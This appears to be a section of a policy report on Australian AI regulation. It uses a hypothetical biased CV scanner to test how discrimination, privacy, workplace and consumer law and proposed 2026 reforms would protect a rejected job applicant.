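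### An employer buys a CV scanner

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a CV scanner from a small software company and receives 10,000 applications, half of them from women, who are as well qualified as the men. The scanner passes 130 men and 70 women to the recruitment team, which is 2.6% of the men and 1.4% of the women. Nobody programmed the scanner to prefer men. It was trained on old hiring records and marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children.

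Under the 2024 proposal, the software company would have had to test the scanner before selling it, check the records it learned from and complete a conformity assessment. A good test would have exposed the difference in how the scanner treated men and women. The supermarket would then have had to monitor the results, train someone who could overrule the scanner, tell applicants that software was reading their CVs, and give them a way to complain. Both companies would have had a legal reason to look for the problem, although a careless test could still have missed it.

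Discrimination law gives a rejected woman her best chance today. The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 covers practices that disadvantage women, even if the employer did not intend it. She could complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle disputes, and then go to court. She would have to show that the screening disadvantaged women, and the supermarket would have to prove that it was reasonable. Since October 2024, someone who loses such a case has generally not had to pay the employer's legal costs. Her main problem would be getting evidence in the first place, because she has only a rejection email and the supermarket holds the figures showing that 130 men and 70 women got through.

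The Act also requires employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work. Parliament added this duty in 2022, mainly to deal with sexual harassment, but it probably extends to hiring. For a large company, testing a scanner that reads 10,000 applications would be an obvious measure. The Commission can investigate without a complaint. Federal law has no equivalent duty for race, age or disability, though the supermarket could still lose a discrimination case if its scanner marked down older applicants.

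Workplace law is less useful to her. The Fair Work Act 2009 bans employers from refusing to hire someone because of their sex, race, age or certain other characteristics, and the employer has to prove that it had a different reason. Courts usually look at the reasons of the person who made the decision, so a recruiter who never saw her application could truthfully deny rejecting her for being a woman. Work health and safety law mostly protects people while they are working, so it does little for someone who was not hired.

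Consumer law protects the supermarket more than the applicant. If the software company advertised its scanner as free of bias without testing it, the supermarket might have a claim for misleading conduct. The applicant bought nothing, but a separate ban on misleading job seekers might help her if the supermarket had promised that a person would read every CV.

Under privacy law, she can ask to see the personal information the supermarket holds about her, which may include her score. The supermarket can refuse if giving her access would reveal an evaluation from a commercially sensitive decision-making process. Even if she gets her score, she will not know how the scanner scored everyone else. The Privacy Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less.

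| Question | 2024 proposal | General law |
|---|---|---|
| Must the software company test for bias before sale? | Yes | No specific duty |
| Must the supermarket check the results? | Yes | Probably, for sex discrimination; no specific duty for race, age or disability |
| Will the applicant learn that software screened her? | Yes, the supermarket must tell her | Only from the privacy policy, from 10 December 2026 |
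| Can she challenge the result? | Yes, through the supermarket's own process | Yes, through an outside body or a court |
| Who is liable for a biased result? | Left open | Mainly the supermarket |

In the last row's case, the supermarket carries most of the legal risk even though the software company has most of the information. A large buyer can demand test results before it signs a contract, but a café owner who subscribes to the same scanner online probably cannot.

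### The automated-decision rules that start on 10 December 2026

New privacy rules start a month after Albanese's announcement and, unlike the six duties he announced, are already law. Mills says they come from the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. Parliament gave organisations two years to prepare.

The rules apply to businesses and federal agencies that the Privacy Act covers. An organisation has to add information to its privacy policy if all of the following are true:

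- it has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
- the program uses that person's personal information.

The policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes by itself, and the kinds it helps people make. The rules cover decisions made from 10 December onwards, even if the organisation installed the program years earlier. They also cover software too simple to be called AI.

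The supermarket would almost certainly have to comply. Its recruiters choose whom to hire, but the scanner first removes 98% of the applicants, which seems clearly to be directly related to the decision. The Act's examples of significant decisions cover government benefits, contracts and access to important services, but not hiring. However, the list is not exhaustive, and losing the chance of a job is at least as serious as some of the examples.

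The supermarket could comply with a sentence or two in its privacy policy, such as a statement that it uses software to shortlist applicants from their work history and qualifications. It would not have to tell each applicant, explain a score, test for bias or let anyone request a human review. Few job applicants read privacy policies, so the rules may be more useful to journalists, unions and regulators, who can search many companies' policies to find out which ones use such software and then ask how well it works.

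In 2023 the government agreed that people should have a stronger protection, the right to ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision with a significant effect was made. The Senate committee recommended the same right in 2024. The Act passed that year did not include it, so it now depends on the next round of privacy reform.

### The five priorities of July 2026

The government's fullest response to the gap is a set of AI consumer safety priorities. It released them on 20 July 2026, five days after Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, according to the law firm Gadens. Rowland and colleagues assigned each priority to a minister but set no deadlines.

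| Priority | Stage in July 2026 | Whom it would bind | Likely help for the rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Promise to legislate | AI companies and online services | Little, unless it covers business software |
| Second round of privacy reform | Consultation | Organisations under the Privacy Act | Possibly a right to an explanation |
| AI safety in the workplace | Talks between government, business and unions | Nobody yet | Depends on what they agree |
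| Consumer law | Study of options | Businesses that sell to consumers | None |
| Automated decisions by government | Framework to be developed | Federal agencies | None against a private employer |

The digital duty of care is the most ambitious of the five. Online safety law mostly relies on users to complain about harmful material. A duty of care would require companies to assess and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, which was also the purpose of the 2024 guardrails. A chatbot company might have to check how its product responds to a suicidal teenager. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to a CV scanner, because its customers are businesses and the people it could harm never use it. That would depend on how Parliament defines the services covered. Google was criticising a "new Australian internet safety bill" by November, according to a headline published alongside iTnews' *Gov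 proposes AI safety regulator*. That bill may contain the duty of care.

Privacy reform could do more for job applicants. Gadens expects changes to the rules on consent and notification, and tighter limits on how organisations collect and use personal information. It also lists a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and a children's privacy code, but Parliament had already legislated for both in 2024. A right to an explanation would help the woman in the example most. If the supermarket had to tell her that the scanner had marked her down for a gap in employment, she could take that explanation to the Human Rights Commission.

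The workplace priority is the least definite. Amanda Rishworth, the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, leads it through the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, where government, business and unions discuss the effects of AI on work. Safety is one of five areas the forum has agreed to work on. The forum could recommend a law or a code of practice, but both sides would have to accept the recommendation first, and neither side could enforce it.

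In consumer law, the government is looking at two fairly new practices, surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents. In surveillance pricing, a shop uses personal data to estimate how much each customer is willing to pay. Shopping by AI agents raises the question of who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. Neither practice involves hiring, lending or insurance decisions.

The last priority responds to the failure of the Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019 the federal government used an automated method of averaging people's incomes to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often unlawfully. In July 2023 a royal commission into the scheme recommended reform of automated decision-making. Three years later the government was still promising to develop a framework. It would cover only federal agencies, not state governments, which run most hospitals,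 schools and police forces.

Fraser (2026), a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that most of the list had already been announced. The government had committed to the digital duty of care in late 2024 and had been consulting on it since 2025. The Attorney-General had promised in 2024 to consult on the second round of privacy reform. Fraser also notes that the government spent 15 months and $200,000 setting up an expert AI advisory body, then scrapped it in February 2026.

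He also complains that nobody is responsible for making the five priorities work together. The Office of AI might do it, but the ministers did not give it that job. This matters in the hiring example because the applicant's problem crosses several portfolios. The Attorney-General is responsible for privacy and discrimination law, and Rishworth for employment law. If each waits for the other to act, neither will help the applicant. But dividing the work also makes conflicting rules less likely, because the officials writing them already know privacy or employment law.

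### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Dynamic Business reported that the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence supported the proposed regulator in its final report of November 2026. It said the committee also wanted the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, to see frontier models early, in line with the committee's October letter.

Its advice on high-risk uses seems to have been more general. Jo Gaines, an executive at the software company Asana, described it as a call for a "risk-based framework focused on transparency, accountability and human oversight". Both the 2024 guardrails and the voluntary guidance of 2025 would fit that description. The Senate committee had been much clearer in 2024, when it asked for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses. A government could accept the new recommendation, as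 Gaines describes it, without passing such a law.

The committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and genuine consultation before AI tools go into use, according to Dynamic Business. Many employers already have to consult staff about major changes in technology, but the standard clause in Australia's industry-wide employment awards applies only once the employer has made a definite decision. By then the company may have signed a contract with the software supplier. Earlier consultation would let staff influence which product it buys. But employers could still choose not to consult early, and job applicants would be left out because they are not yet staff.

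The payroll company ADP gave Dynamic Business survey results that help explain the recommendation. ADP found that 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13% expected it to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities over the next year. Some of the other 87% may have expected no change.

The committee also recommended giving people more control over the use of their image, voice and likeness in AI-generated content. It wanted AI companies to pay Australian creators for using their work in training, with penalties for companies that refuse.

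The committee proposed a new parliamentary committee to provide continuing oversight of AI. Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, from an earlier inquiry by the public accounts committee, proposes a statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies. Such a committee would be permanent unless Parliament repealed the Act that created it. A committee that the two chambers create by resolution ends when Parliament is dissolved for an election, and the next Parliament has to decide whether to revive it. Either kind of committee could question the supermarket's managers in public, but it could not order them to test the scanner.

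David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, wrote a 69-page dissent. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes him at length. He accused Labor and the Coalition of putting the interests of foreign AI companies ahead of Australians', and said the majority was silent or too weak on issues that worried the public. He called for a 5% levy on data centres' revenue, a pause on approving new centres until strict rules are in place, and no change to copyright law without the consent of most rights holders.

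Pocock's evidence for stronger safeguards may well support rules on high-risk uses, but the proposals reported in the newspaper are about data centres and copyright and would not affect the scanner. The dissent shows that some critics thought the bipartisan majority was too friendly to industry. This could matter in the Senate, where the government needs votes from outside Labor.

### Unions and others who want rules for high-risk uses

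Parliamentary committees have asked for such rules more than once. In 2025, a few months after the Senate committee's report, a House of Representatives committee examining workplace technology recommended classing AI used in employment decisions as high-risk, with mandatory guardrails. It also wanted to ban employers from letting AI make final decisions without human oversight, especially in human resources, according to IDM's *AI in the Workplace*.

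A ban on final decisions by AI might not help the woman in the example, because a person chooses the supermarket's new staff from the 200 applications that the scanner passes on. The scanner rejects the other 9,800 before anyone reads them. The ban would have to cover rejections at every stage, and the human reviewer would need enough time to do more than approve a list.

The House committee was worried about staff as well as applicants. It called employers' surveillance and data collection "concerning and excessive", according to Information Age's *Using AI to hire workers is high risk*. The committee also wanted changes to privacy and employment law and a code of practice for AI and automated decisions at work, Brookes reports in *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*. A code could help small employers, who need to know what to ask a software supplier.

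The ACTU, the main union body, strongly welcomed the November announcement but wanted workers protected from employers too. It said workers' rights had to address the "harmful deployment of AI" by companies that use it to cut jobs, intensify work or make jobs worse. It noted that the airline Qantas had announced 850 job cuts the same day while speeding up its use of AI, and also mentioned dismissals at the banks NAB and ANZ and at the design software company Canva.

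High-risk guardrails would address only part of this. They would require employers to test software that ranks applicants or sets rosters, and to tell people about it, but would not stop a company from replacing staff with software that works well. The ACTU's 2025 proposal to make employers reach an agreement with staff before introducing AI is aimed more directly at job losses. It would give staff much more power than consultation does, and employers would object that it could let unions block useful technology.

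The Australian Services Union made a related argument to the parliamentary committee in October. It wanted a "worker-first approach" and more openness about the changes employers expect AI to bring (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). FST Media reports that the Financial Services Union, which backed a dedicated law in 2024, had also pushed for one of the Senate committee's recommendations on involving workers.

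Scientists and researchers, including the Australian Academy of Science in 2024, have also supported guardrails. Fraser regards the guardrails as basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency, and criticises the government for dropping them with almost no explanation. He would also give the AI Safety Institute stronger powers over both developers and the organisations that use AI. He thinks the digital duty of care is the most promising option because it could cover many kinds of harm. It might, but a duty broad enough to cover a CV scanner would closely resemble the proposal the government abandoned.

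### The case for relying on existing law

Supporters of existing law can point out that sex discrimination is illegal whether it comes from a recruiter or a scanner. The Productivity Commission wanted AI-specific rules only where general law could not control a risk, and the Treasury concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit for AI. In their 2024 dissent, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds warned against rules that would hinder the opportunities AI presents, including new jobs.

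Rules aimed only at AI could also push employers back to human recruiters, who discriminate too. In a field experiment published in 2012, Alison Booth, Andrew Leigh (now the assistant minister in charge of the consumer law priority) and Elena Varganova sent Australian employers more than 4,000 fictional job applications. Applicants with Chinese names had to send 68% more applications than those with Anglo-Saxon names to get the same number of interviews. It is much easier to test a CV scanner for this bias than to test a recruiter, because an employer can run the same CV through the scanner under two different names and compare the scores.

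This is a good argument for letting employers use AI, but it also supports requiring them to test it. If testing is cheap and finds bias that people would miss, a duty to test would cost employers little. Without one, employers may still choose not to test, especially when a bad result could be used against them in court.

The scale at which AI can be used is another reason for caution. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay told the Senate inquiry that AI can reproduce human error on a large scale, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*. Deakin Law School argued in the same inquiry that violations that would otherwise affect a few people can become systemic. An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can apply to another company, but if 50 companies use the same AI scanner, she may face the same bias at all of them, and each company will see only its own results.

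Existing law also depends on people noticing the harm. A rejected applicant usually cannot do this, and the new privacy rules will give her little information. This would count as a gap under the Productivity Commission's own method, because the law bans the harm but gives people few ways to discover it.

Parliament could fill much of that gap without a law about AI. The Human Rights Commission proposed in 2021 that employers and others should have a positive duty to prevent every kind of discrimination covered by federal law. Under that duty, the supermarket would need to take reasonable steps against bias by race, age and disability as well as sex, whether it used a scanner or a recruiter. The duty would not bind the company that built the scanner, so the supermarket would have to get the test results through its contract, and the café owner would have to rely on whatever the software company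 chose to publish.
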